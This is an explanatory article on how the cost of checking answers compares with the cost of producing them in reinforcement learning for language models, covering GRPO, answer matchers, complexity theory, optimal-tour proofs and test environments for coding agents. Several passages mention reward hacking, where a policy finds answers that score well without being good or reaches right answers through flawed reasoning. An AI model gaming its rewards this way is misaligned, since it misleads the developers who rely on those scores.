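# When Checking an Answer Costs More Than Producing It

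## What exactly is being compared?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result, and the training process adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it as a late stage of training. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) points out that this stage favours probable text over correct text, so a model can write fluently but still get facts wrong or ignore instructions. Reinforcement learning works on whole answers, and it needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones but no example answer to imitate.

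Producing an answer takes computation. Checking it takes resources too, whether the check is a glance at an answer key, a run of a test suite, a reading by a second model or, in some fields, a laboratory experiment. Which takes more depends on the task and, less obviously, on the unit used to measure them.

### One training step

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides a training system into a generator, an environment and a trainer, and each step passes through them in that order. The generator runs the policy, the model being trained, on a batch of tasks. Each complete attempt at a task is a rollout. In the environment, a checker (many papers call it a "verifier") gives each rollout a verdict or a score, which becomes the reward. The trainer then changes the policy's numerical weights to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more probable, and sends the new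 weights to the generator for the next step.

To make that change the trainer has to know what counts as a good reward for a given task. The older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network to estimate this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which has since become the standard among openly published models. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward counts only in relation to the others:

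advantage of a rollout = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a task asks for the probability that two fair coins land the same way up, and the policy gets two of eight attempts right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

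GRPO does without the second network, which is usually about as large as the policy itself, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model. But GRPO relies more on the checker. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run it with far more attempts per task than PPO, since each attempt is scored relative to the others in its group, and every attempt needs a verdict. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which required 512 verdicts per training step. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual group size.

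Some of those verdicts teach the policy nothing. If all eight attempts at the coin problem succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. In one run, Chen and colleagues gave a coding agent tasks that were too easy for it, and every attempt passed on an average of 55% of the problems. Checking those attempts took as much work as checking any others.

### Where the reward comes from

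GRPO settles how rewards turn into updates. It leaves open what produces the rewards, and here there have been two main answers.

The earlier source of reward is a reward model, a network that reads an answer, usually once, and outputs a score. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train the reward model to predict those preferences, and the policy then trains against the model's scores. The later approach is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a programmed check that gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. It used about 30,000 such tasks, half of them school and competition mathematics problems with a known final answer and half instructions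 whose fulfilment a short program can confirm. The choice of reward source is independent of the choice of training algorithm. *Tulu 3* combined RLVR with PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* combined GRPO with a learned reward model.

A programmed check can still be wrong. In the coin example, the answer key holds "1/2". One of the two right attempts ends in "1/2" and the other in "0.5". A crude checker that searches the last line for the characters "1/2" accepts the first and rejects the second. It also accepts a wrong attempt that ends "either 1/2 or 1/4". The checker's true positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, is one in two, or 50%. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is one in six, or 17%. Two of the eight attempts still earn a reward, so the average is still 0.25 and doesn't reveal the errors, but the update now strengthens a hedged answer and weakens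 a right one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives a less artificial case. A checker that compares strings can reject 1/e² − 1/6 because the key has (6 − e²)/6e², the same number.

Measuring either rate requires a more trustworthy verdict for comparison. A reference checker is the resource-intensive check whose verdict counts as correct in a given setting. A learned checker is a model used to predict that verdict, or a human judge's. In one experiment, Plesner and colleagues had a language model read a program and its tests and predict which tests would pass, then scored the predictions by running the tests. Running the tests was the reference only by convention, since, as they acknowledge, a finite set of tests cannot establish that a program is correct on every input. Learned checkers include the reward models just described and generative judges,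 which write out some reasoning before the verdict and so use more compute per answer.

DeepSeek used rules to score mathematics, code and logic, and two reward models to score general helpfulness and safety. It said it avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they led to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy finds answers that score well without being good, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation.

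### The cost ratio and its units

The cost ratio is the cost of checking one answer divided by the cost of producing it, both in the same unit. A ratio of 0.01 means that checking adds a negligible 1% to the cost of producing the answer, and a ratio of 10 means that checking makes up most of the total cost.

Producing and checking an answer are hard to measure in "the same unit" because they usually run on different hardware. Policies run on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel and are expensive to rent. Test suites and proof checkers mostly run on the cores of ordinary processors, which are slow at such arithmetic but cheap to rent. In an invented example, a GPU works on fifty rollouts at once and finishes them in 100 seconds, so each uses two seconds of GPU time. Checking one rollout means running a test suite for 50 seconds on four cores. The GPU rents for $3.60 an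 hour and each core for 3.6 cents an hour.

| Unit | Producing one answer | Checking it | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 200 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.005 |
| Processor time | 2 GPU-seconds | 200 core-seconds | 100 |
| Elapsed time | 100 seconds | 50 seconds | 0.5 |
| Money | $0.002 | $0.002 | 1 |

The task is the same in every row, yet the ratio varies by a factor of 20,000. Counting operations works well when a policy and a grading model run on the same kind of chip, but it is nearly useless for a test suite, which spends much of its time loading files. Processor time is misleading whenever the processors differ. Money comes closest to a common measure, but the amount depends on rental prices and on how well the operator schedules the work.

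Scheduling can change the ratio a lot. In the invented case, the ratio in money is 1 only if the GPU moves on to other tasks while the tests run. If it waits while all fifty test suites run in parallel, it is idle for 50 seconds, which adds one GPU-second per rollout and raises the ratio to 1.5. If the suites run one after another, the wait is 2,500 seconds and the ratio is 26.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained policies to prove theorems. The GPU generated a proof step in milliseconds, then waited seconds for the proof-checking program, which ran on a CPU. Measured in elapsed time, checking a step therefore took hundreds or thousands of times as long as generating it. GPU utilisation fell below 10%, even though the GPU's memory was full. Li and Shi regard this as a property of the workload rather than a general rule, and recommend running many checkers beside each GPU. DeepSeek had a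 milder form of the problem. Its rule-based checks needed no GPU memory but tended to be slow, so its engineers ran them at the same time as other stages of the training step. *RollArt* (2025) describes a system that separates the work further, using one kind of GPU for training, another for generation, CPUs for the environments that agents act in, and short-lived rented computing for the rewards.

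For agents that search the web, effort can also be measured in tool calls, the requests a model sends to outside software. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that on most search tasks, checking an answer takes fewer calls than finding it, and that the gap widens as the tasks get harder. Tool calls are easy to count, but they leave out the text a model writes between calls.

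A coding agent may run the tests itself several times before it submits its program. Those runs count as part of producing the answer, and only the final run that sets the reward counts as checking it, even if both use the same command on the same machine.

### Fixed and marginal cost

So far the ratio has included only the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more check once a checker exists. Writing the answer key, building the test environment or labelling data for a learned checker is a fixed cost, and it can be far larger. Barber and Denain gathered input from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and heard that a single training task with its grader commonly costs $200 to $2,000. A simulated website for agents to practise on costs around $20,000. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack, though one copy can be used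 for hundreds of tasks.

If F is the fixed cost, m the marginal cost of a check, p the cost of producing an answer and n the number of checks over the checker's useful life, then

cost ratio = (m + F/n) ÷ p

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a rollout on a demanding task to reach half a million tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of the model Grok 4 at the time, p is $7.50. If a task costs $1,000 to build and ten cents per check, and a developer uses it in one training run with 64 attempts, checking costs 2.1 times as much as producing, and nearly all of the checking cost comes from building the task. Over five such runs the ratio drops to 0.43, and over a hundred to 0.03. The two costs are equal at about 135 checks. The ratio cannot fall below 0.013 however often the task is reused, because each check still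 costs ten cents.

Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize builds such tasks, use the same $7.50 to argue that developers should spend more on each task. With 64 attempts, a task uses $480 of computation per run, or $2,400 over five runs, so they consider it a false economy to save a few hundred dollars on building it. They attribute the group size of 64 to the training of DeepSeek-R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives 16, which would cut the figures to $120 and $600. A smaller group also spreads the fixed cost over fewer checks. The invented $1,000 task, used in a single run with 16 attempts, has a ratio of 8.3.

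Learned checkers also take data and compute to train before they can check any answers. DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers to train its helpfulness model and 106,000 labelled answers to train its safety model. On eight GPUs, the smallest *Tulu 3* reward model took 9 hours to train, and the reinforcement learning run for the policy of the same size took 65 hours. The reward model used about 14% as much GPU time, excluding the cost of the preference data.

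The reward models and tasks covered by the fixed cost also become less useful as training proceeds. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a policy that has since changed, and it tried retraining the reward model along with the policy. Tasks with programmed checks become less useful for a different reason. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the policy passes it around 70% of the time, since the policy then has little left to learn from it. So a developer can't raise n at will.

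### Verifier's law

The best-known claim about how checking affects training comes from a short 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks "verifiable" down into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds at most, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality, and solutions to the same problem can be ranked by quality instead of only sorted into right and wrong. Wei's explanation is that a network can iterate quickly under these conditions, taking many training steps with plenty of signal in each.

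Wei also describes how to make a task easier to check by doing more work up front so that each later check takes less. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but someone who writes good tests once can then check any number of programs quickly. DeepSeek did this for more than 7,600 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public. It had a model write candidate tests, threw out those that correct programs failed, and kept sets that exposed programs known to be wrong.

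As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that most have so far been solved. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. A sample made up almost entirely of easily checked tasks cannot show how much harder training becomes when checking takes more effort. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training set because their correctness was hard to determine. That choice is consistent with the law, but the run does not show how well a policy would have learned from proofs that take a lot of work to check.

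"Proportional" is a loose word here. Wei gives no scale for verifiability, and money is not among the five properties. Wei's limit of a few seconds is absolute, but Li and Shi were held up by a relative delay. Their proof checker returned results within seconds, which is fast enough by Wei's standard, but the policy needed only milliseconds, so the GPU was idle for most of the run.

The law therefore describes training on tasks whose answers are already easy to check, and Wei acknowledges that not all tasks are like this. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years.

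## Is checking always easier than solving?

Wei's essay and diet examples contradict the common expectation that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. The expectation fits everyday experience, since reading a paper is quicker than writing one, and an auditor can often catch a fraud with far less effort than went into it. The precise version of the idea comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size.

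### Problems with quick checks

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists call such a proof a certificate, and the word also fits any extra material that comes with an answer and makes it easier to check.

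A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Suppose five towns have the roads A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A and A–C, and someone proposes the order A, B, C, D, E. The checker accepts it after confirming that each town appears once and that all five roads exist, including the one from E back to A. It rejects A, C, B, D, E because no road joins B to D. On a map of 1,000 towns, the check takes 1,000 road lookups. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle is much harder than checking one. Twenty towns can be put in about 61 quadrillion different round-trip orders. Good algorithms skip most of them, but the time that every known method takes on the hardest maps still grows exponentially with the number of towns.

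P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most researchers expect that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems with quick checks have no quick solution, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that complexity theorists have seen this counterpart as a warm-up to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show how much more work solving takes than checking for any particular task, since it would concern the hardest cases of a problem as the size grows without limit.

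Matrix multiplication has a gap between checking and solving that doesn't depend on a conjecture. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, which are n-by-n tables of numbers. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ steps. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks the claim without computing the product. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or about 3n² steps.

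If C is right, the two results always agree, so C always passes. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column j. Switching the j-th number in r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can't agree both times. The results therefore differ for at least half of all possible lists, and the chance that a wrong C passes 20 rounds with fresh random lists is below one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the schoolbook method takes a billion steps, while 20 rounds of checking take 60 million, or 6% as many.

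Faster ways of multiplying exist, but on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the number of steps must grow roughly as n to the power 2.25, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For decades, many researchers had expected the best possible method to take little more than n² steps, which would have nearly closed the gap. Freivalds' test is therefore faster than any possible method of multiplying once the matrices are large enough. The guaranteed advantage grows slowly, however, and the matrices need 10,000 times as many rows for it to increase tenfold.

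### Claims about every input

When the answer is a Hamiltonian cycle or a matrix product, the claim concerns a single object, and the checker has all of it. Many other answers lack this property. For example, "This program has no bug" is a claim about every input the program might receive. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. The opposite claim, that the program does have a bug, can be very quick to check, because a single failing input is a certificate for it. A formal proof can serve as a certificate that no bug exists, but someone has to write the proof first.

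Checking whether a program halts can be harder than writing one that does. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and exits. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it eventually halts. A checker can run the program and wait, which settles the question if the program halts, but while the program is still running, waiting doesn't show whether it ever will.

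With factoring, too, an answer can be harder to check than to produce, although no theorem rules out a fast check. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant. But if someone receives only the product, no published method lets them confirm on an ordinary computer, in a practical amount of time, that it has exactly two prime factors. If they also receive the factors, they can multiply them and test that each is prime almost at once.

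In a short online post, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the halting problem to argue that checking is not always easier than solving. He pointed out that NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than solving within that class. This is a much weaker claim than the one people draw from it. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

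Several commenters thought the comparison was uneven. In the P versus NP question, somebody has to solve the problem they are given, but in Wentworth's example the producer picks an easy case while the checker has to be ready for any case. One commenter added that if both face the same problem, and the checker can decide what counts as a proof, checking can never be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself.

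That reply caps the cost ratio at about 1 only where the producer solves the problem reliably, and a policy often doesn't. It may guess the right answer with far less work than it would take to establish that the answer is right, so the checker has to do work that the policy never did.

Another commenter argued that a checker doesn't need to judge every possible answer. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and some agreement about what "tall" means, but the checker can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if the task is to write a program that halts, and someone submits one that halts only if ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction, the checker can ask for one that plainly halts. Many websites already follow this policy with HTML. Because harmful HTML is hard to tell from harmless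 HTML, they reject both and let users write in a simpler notation in which harmful code can't be written.

Wentworth answered that difficult cases don't arise only by accident, because a producer under pressure to pass will look for answers that seem fine but aren't. A checker who misses the flaw has no reason to check again. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. The commenter replied that a second AI system could search for the flaws, and that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once someone points to it. For example, lay readers can easily see through entries to a contest for deceptively written C programs after an explanation. Wentworth was not persuaded, because nobody's examples would include flaws that nobody can recognise. Another participant noted that confirming individual flaws does not show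 that none remain.

The exchange did not settle how common such hidden flaws are, but it distinguished two abilities that are both called "checking". One is recognising a flaw that someone has pointed out, and the other is being sure that there is no flaw at all. Rewarding correct programs requires something close to the second ability.

### What it costs to ask again

The commenters treated a rejected answer as free. In training, each one is a rollout that the developer has paid for. If a rollout costs p, a check costs m and the checker accepts a share f of all answers, then

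cost per accepted answer = (p + m) ÷ f

Suppose a rollout takes 1 unit of work and half of all rollouts are right. A full check takes 10 units and identifies every right answer. A quick check takes 0.1 units and accepts only the right answers it can follow. The table applies these invented figures to groups of eight rollouts, as in GRPO, and assumes every rollout has the same chance of success. A group gives no training signal if all eight verdicts are the same.

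| Check | Share of answers accepted | Cost per accepted answer | Groups without signal | Cost per group with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 22 | 1% | 89 |
| Quick, follows 1 in 10 right answers | 5% | 22 | 66% | 26 |
| Quick, follows 1 in 50 right answers | 1% | 110 | 92% | 114 |

The reply therefore holds in many cases. A quick check that can verify only a tenth of the right answers takes no more work per accepted answer than the full check, and less than a third as much work per group that the policy can learn from. The full check takes less work only when answers the quick check can verify become very rare.

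However, the signal is also worse, because in a typical group with one accepted answer, about three of the seven rejected ones are right, and the update makes them less likely along with the wrong ones. Whether this does harm depends on the task. If right answers can usually be written in a form that the checker can verify, training pushes the policy towards that form, the acceptance rate rises and each accepted answer takes fewer rollouts. For example, a policy may learn to write simple programs because the checker rejects tangled ones, which may be what the developer wants. If a task has no right answer that the checker can verify, sampling more rollouts won't produce one.

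The example also assumes that the quick check never accepts a wrong answer. Wentworth's objection applies to this assumption. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so it will find and reinforce convincing wrong answers even if no one intends to deceive. The rule "reject what you can't follow" helps only if the checker can tell when it has failed to follow an answer.

### Learning to check without learning to solve

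The checkers so far have been people or programs. When the checker is a trained model, it is unclear whether it can learn to recognise right answers without also learning to produce them. If it couldn't, training a checker would be as hard as training a solver wherever solving is hard.

The doubt is most pressing for an implicit reward model, a language model whose own probabilities serve as the score. The reward for an answer is

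reward = β × ln(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model)

where β is a fixed positive number and the reference model is usually the same model before training. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable. Raising the scores of right answers therefore means making the model more likely to write them, which looks very much like learning to solve the task.

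Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a language model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without learning to produce right ones. An answer's score is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under a reference model. They call a model a verifier with margin δ if every right answer scores at least δ more than every wrong answer to the same question. Their proof builds such a verifier from the reference model by multiplying the probability of each right answer by e^(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every right answer now scores exactly δ more than every wrong one. Because the rescaling only lowers probabilities, the verifier is at most e^(δ/β) times as likely as the reference model to write a right answer.

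If that factor is 10 and the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the new model solves it at most once in 100 million attempts, even though it ranks every answer to it correctly. More generally, if the reference model's chance of success falls so steeply with problem size that repeated sampling is impractical, the same can be true of a model that verifies answers perfectly.

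The results of an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles were consistent with the theorem. Razin and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on maps that each came with two orders of the towns, one a valid cycle and the other not. On new maps, the implicit reward model gave the valid cycle the higher score 99.3% of the time. A conventional reward model, which has a separate output for the score, did so 98.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the implicit model to write cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for the maps it had trained on.

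The theorem shows that a suitable model exists by constructing it from the complete set of right answers, which a developer doesn't have. It puts no limit on how large the model must be, how many labelled answers it needs or how much computation each check takes. In the experiment, the labels took little effort to produce because a few lines of code can test a cycle. That code would also have checked answers with far less computation than the trained model, since a network of that size performs about two billion arithmetic operations for every token it reads. A developer has reason to train a checker when the reference checker takes a lot of work to run, but then producing the labels takes a lot of work too.

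### The shortest tour

Checking whether a single solution is optimal can take decades of processor time. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Checking the length of a proposed trip only requires adding up its distances, but checking that it is the shortest requires ruling out every other trip.

The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes both finding a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proving it the shortest. In December 2024 the team sent a table of distances to Keld Helsgaun, whose program LKH searches for short tours using heuristics, rules that tend to work but guarantee nothing. Helsgaun had a tour within an hour and one about 0.1% shorter the next day. Three more independent runs produced tours of the same length. The team then spent three months and roughly 44 years of processor time proving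 that no shorter tour exists. If Helsgaun had used 100 processor cores for a full day, a hypothetical figure, the proof would still have taken about 160 times as much processor time.

The proof works by raising a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. The team relaxed the problem so that a tour could use a fraction of a road, for instance half of one and half of another. The relaxed problem still allows every real tour, so its shortest solution cannot be longer than the shortest real tour. The team's software then added rules that every real tour obeys but the current fractional solution breaks, and each one pushed the bound up. When progress slowed, the software split the problem in two, for example into tours that use a certain road and tours that don't, and bounded each part separately. The search tree grew to 2,121 problems, including the original and every part that the software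 later split again. The proof was complete once the bounds showed that none of the unsplit parts could contain a tour shorter than Helsgaun's.

Size alone does not predict the cost of such a proof. The team's figures for its five largest road maps, with processor times that it calls very rough, are these:

| Stops | Solved | Processor time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 historic sites in the US | 2016 | 231 years | 10 months |
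| 49,687 pubs in the UK | 2018 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 monuments in the Netherlands | 2021 | 97 years | 6 months |
| 40,426 stores in Japan | 2024 | 43 years | 2 months |
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | 2025 | 44 years | 3 months |

The Korean map has twice as many stops as the Japanese one but took about the same processor time. The team had changed its methods in the meantime, but it also wondered if it had been lucky with this map. It didn't have the computing time to find out.

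Without a proof, people tend to judge whether a result is optimal by whether anyone improves on it. Helsgaun's repeated runs made the Waterloo team confident that the tour was at least very close to the shortest. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes a similar attitude to the exponent of 2.25 before OpenAI's proof. Its author would have begun to think 2.25 was optimal if nobody had improved on it for about a month. Such evidence is easy to gather, but its strength depends on how hard people have tried to find something better.

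With a certificate, checking an answer can take far less time than solving the problem. An older problem, finding the shortest tour through 85,900 points in a circuit design, took over 136 years of processor time to solve, although here too a heuristic had already found a tour of the optimal length. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) stored the essential parts of the proof in a compressed file of 8.1 megabytes and wrote a program to check it. The check took 568.9 hours on one processor, about 1/2,100 of the solving time, which the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* gives for the same type of processor.

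Nearly all of the 568.9 hours of checking was spent re-deriving 826 of the added rules from scratch. Confirming the lower bounds in all the separate parts took 70 seconds. Applegate and colleagues could have made the check considerably faster by storing more proofs of these rules in the certificate, but the file would have been much larger.

The ratio of checking time to solving time here depends on who proves that the tour is shortest. If the producer supplies only a heuristic tour, the checker must supply the proof, which takes far more computation than finding the tour. If the producer also supplies the certificate, the ratio drops to about 0.0005, but producing the answer then takes 136 years of processor time. Total computation can therefore be very high even when the ratio is low. The check alone takes nearly 24 days, which would be far too slow for rewarding rollouts.

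Route planning has no single ratio of checking effort to solving effort. The ratio depends on the particular claim and on what certificate, if any, comes with it. In training, the developer chooses which claim to reward. GRPO only needs to know how the attempts in a group compare, so a developer who wants a policy to find better tours can give shorter tours higher rewards. Measuring a tour's length takes one addition per stop, and the developer never has to check whether any tour is the shortest possible.

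## What does it cost to check a final answer or test a program?

Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem takes about as little computation as measuring a tour, if the right answer is already stored. Testing a program takes more. A short program can run by itself, but testing a change to a large piece of software requires installing that software first, which can take far more work than the test.

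### Matching a final answer

An answer matcher finds the final answer in a rollout, removes differences in formatting and compares the result with the answer key. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four matchers. One of them makes up to three comparisons, looking first for identical text, then for numbers that agree to within one part in 10,000, and finally using an algebra program to test whether two expressions are equal. Xin ran the matchers on ordinary processors with a limit of five seconds per check. At the 3.6 cents per core-hour used in the invented example above, a check that took all five seconds would cost $0.00005, or 2.5% of that example's rollout cost.

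In practice, producing the answers takes up nearly all the training time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that it took 91% of the processing time when training a mathematics model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with limits of 32,000 tokens or more. The remaining time included both the checks and the weight updates.

Setting up a matcher takes more work than running it. Besides the answer key, a matcher needs rules for which answers count as equal. Writing them takes time and expertise, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out, and even careful rules miss cases, such as an answer in different units from the key. Matchers therefore err mostly by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements in which at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based matchers accepted were right, but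 the matchers accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongful rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation.

Many of these errors are trivial. Xin took answers from standard datasets, added some synthetic ones, and rewrote them all in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. The four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, and their results differed about half the time. In the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. A policy won't produce these variants at the rates Xin did, so the figures don't show how many rewards a training run would lose, but they suggest that much of the error would be easy to remove.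 The matcher with three comparisons also accepted wrong answers. When the right answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, because it allows an error of one part in 10,000.

Even a perfect matcher checks only the final answer, not how the policy reached it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ways a wrong derivation can end in a right answer. A policy may compute x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value. It may divide by x without ruling out x = 0. Or it may write several confused steps and then state the correct answer, x = 1003, without justification.

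Rollouts that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are common. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the language model Claude judged 2,000 samples from a mathematics model and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with the right final answer. *FAPO* (2025) reports a share of around 30%, which hardly changed during training even as the policy got more answers right. Each of these rollouts earned the same reward as a sound solution. *FAPO* treats them as partly useful, since a policy that cannot yet solve a problem properly may reach the right answer this way first and learn a sound method later. To tell flawed rollouts from sound ones, a person or a model must read the whole derivation, which takes far more work than comparing final answers.

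### Running a short program

A solution to a programming-contest problem is a program that turns given inputs into specified outputs. The checker needs only an interpreter, a list of tests and a time limit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets the limit at three times the running time of a known correct solution, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. The checker rejects any program that doesn't finish in time, including the occasional one that is correct but slow.

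Wrong programs can take longer to check than right ones, because a program stuck in a loop runs until its time limit and then receives no reward. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a training system in which such runs delayed all the other rewards, so that the reward stage took up nearly 22% of training time. Its solution is to record the longest time any correct program has needed on each test, and to stop later programs that exceed that time by some margin.

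### Testing a change to real software

Coding agents work on larger programs. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for them, consists of issues (mostly bug reports) from public software projects. Each issue comes with a snapshot of the project's repository (all its files) and the fix the developers eventually adopted. The agent explores the files, edits them and submits a patch, which is a list of lines to change.

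To check the patch, the training system starts a container, an isolated workspace that holds the project and the right version of everything it depends on. Most systems use Docker, which creates containers from stored images. The system then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, called fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass in *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A fail-to-pass test opens that date, so it fails on the old code and should pass on the patched code. The pass-to-pass tests cover features that already worked, so they catch a patch that stops the crash but breaks something else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

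In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed these stages in Docker and in their own lighter system while training a small policy with 128 environments running at once.

| Average seconds per rollout | Docker | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | 89 | 24 |
| Agent at work | 277 | 248 |
| Computing the reward | 15 | 10 |

With Docker, computing the reward took about 4% as long as producing the patch, if preparing the environment counts as part of producing it. If preparation counts as part of the check instead, the figure rises to 37%. The first comparison is fairer because the agent needs the environment for its own work. The rollouts were also short, because Yuan and colleagues stopped every agent after 300 seconds.

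SWE-MiniSandbox saves time by not using containers. It gives each task a private directory, uses Linux kernel features to hide all other files, and unpacks a stored copy of the Python packages the project needs. Policies trained this way scored within a point of those trained with Docker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by people. Storage for one dataset of 50,000 tasks fell from 295 to 13.5 gigabytes. But the time savings depend on spare capacity. When Yuan and colleagues ran 256 environments on a single machine, preparation took 116 seconds, almost as long as with Docker, and computing the reward took 24 seconds, compared with 17 for Docker. The isolation is also weaker, so the system is less suitable for running code that might be malicious.

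Checking takes an even smaller share of the time when rollouts are longer. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,680 rollouts that took 2,308 seconds on average. Computing the reward took 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the checker, or about 2% to 8% as long as the rollout. They compared the real tests, an existing learned checker called DeepSWE Verifier, and their own learned checker, Dockerless. Dockerless was slower per call than the tests it was meant to replace, and the slowest of the three at 180 seconds, or 7.2% of the combined rollout and checking time. The gap in money is probably wider, because Dockerless runs a nine-billion-parameter model on GPUs, while tests mostly run on cheaper processors.

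### Building the environment

A slower checker can still be worth having because tests need an environment that somebody has to build. Building one means finding compatible versions of all the required packages, installing them, identifying the relevant tests, and writing scripts that run the tests and interpret the results. Developers increasingly give this job to agents, which often fail. *Speculative Forking* (2026) compares four automated builders that use the same language model. An environment counts as working only if its tests reproduce the reported issue and confirm the known fix. The last two columns divide the averages per attempt by the success rate.

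| Builder | Success rate | Minutes per attempt | Model fees per attempt | Hours per working environment | Fees per working environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoLaunch | 11% | 37 | $0.036 | 5.5 | $0.32 |
| SWE-Builder | 18% | 67 | $0.016 | 6.2 | $0.09 |
| MEnvAgent | 24% | 48 | $0.040 | 3.3 | $0.16 |
| SpecBuild | 31% | 28 | $0.048 | 1.5 | $0.16 |

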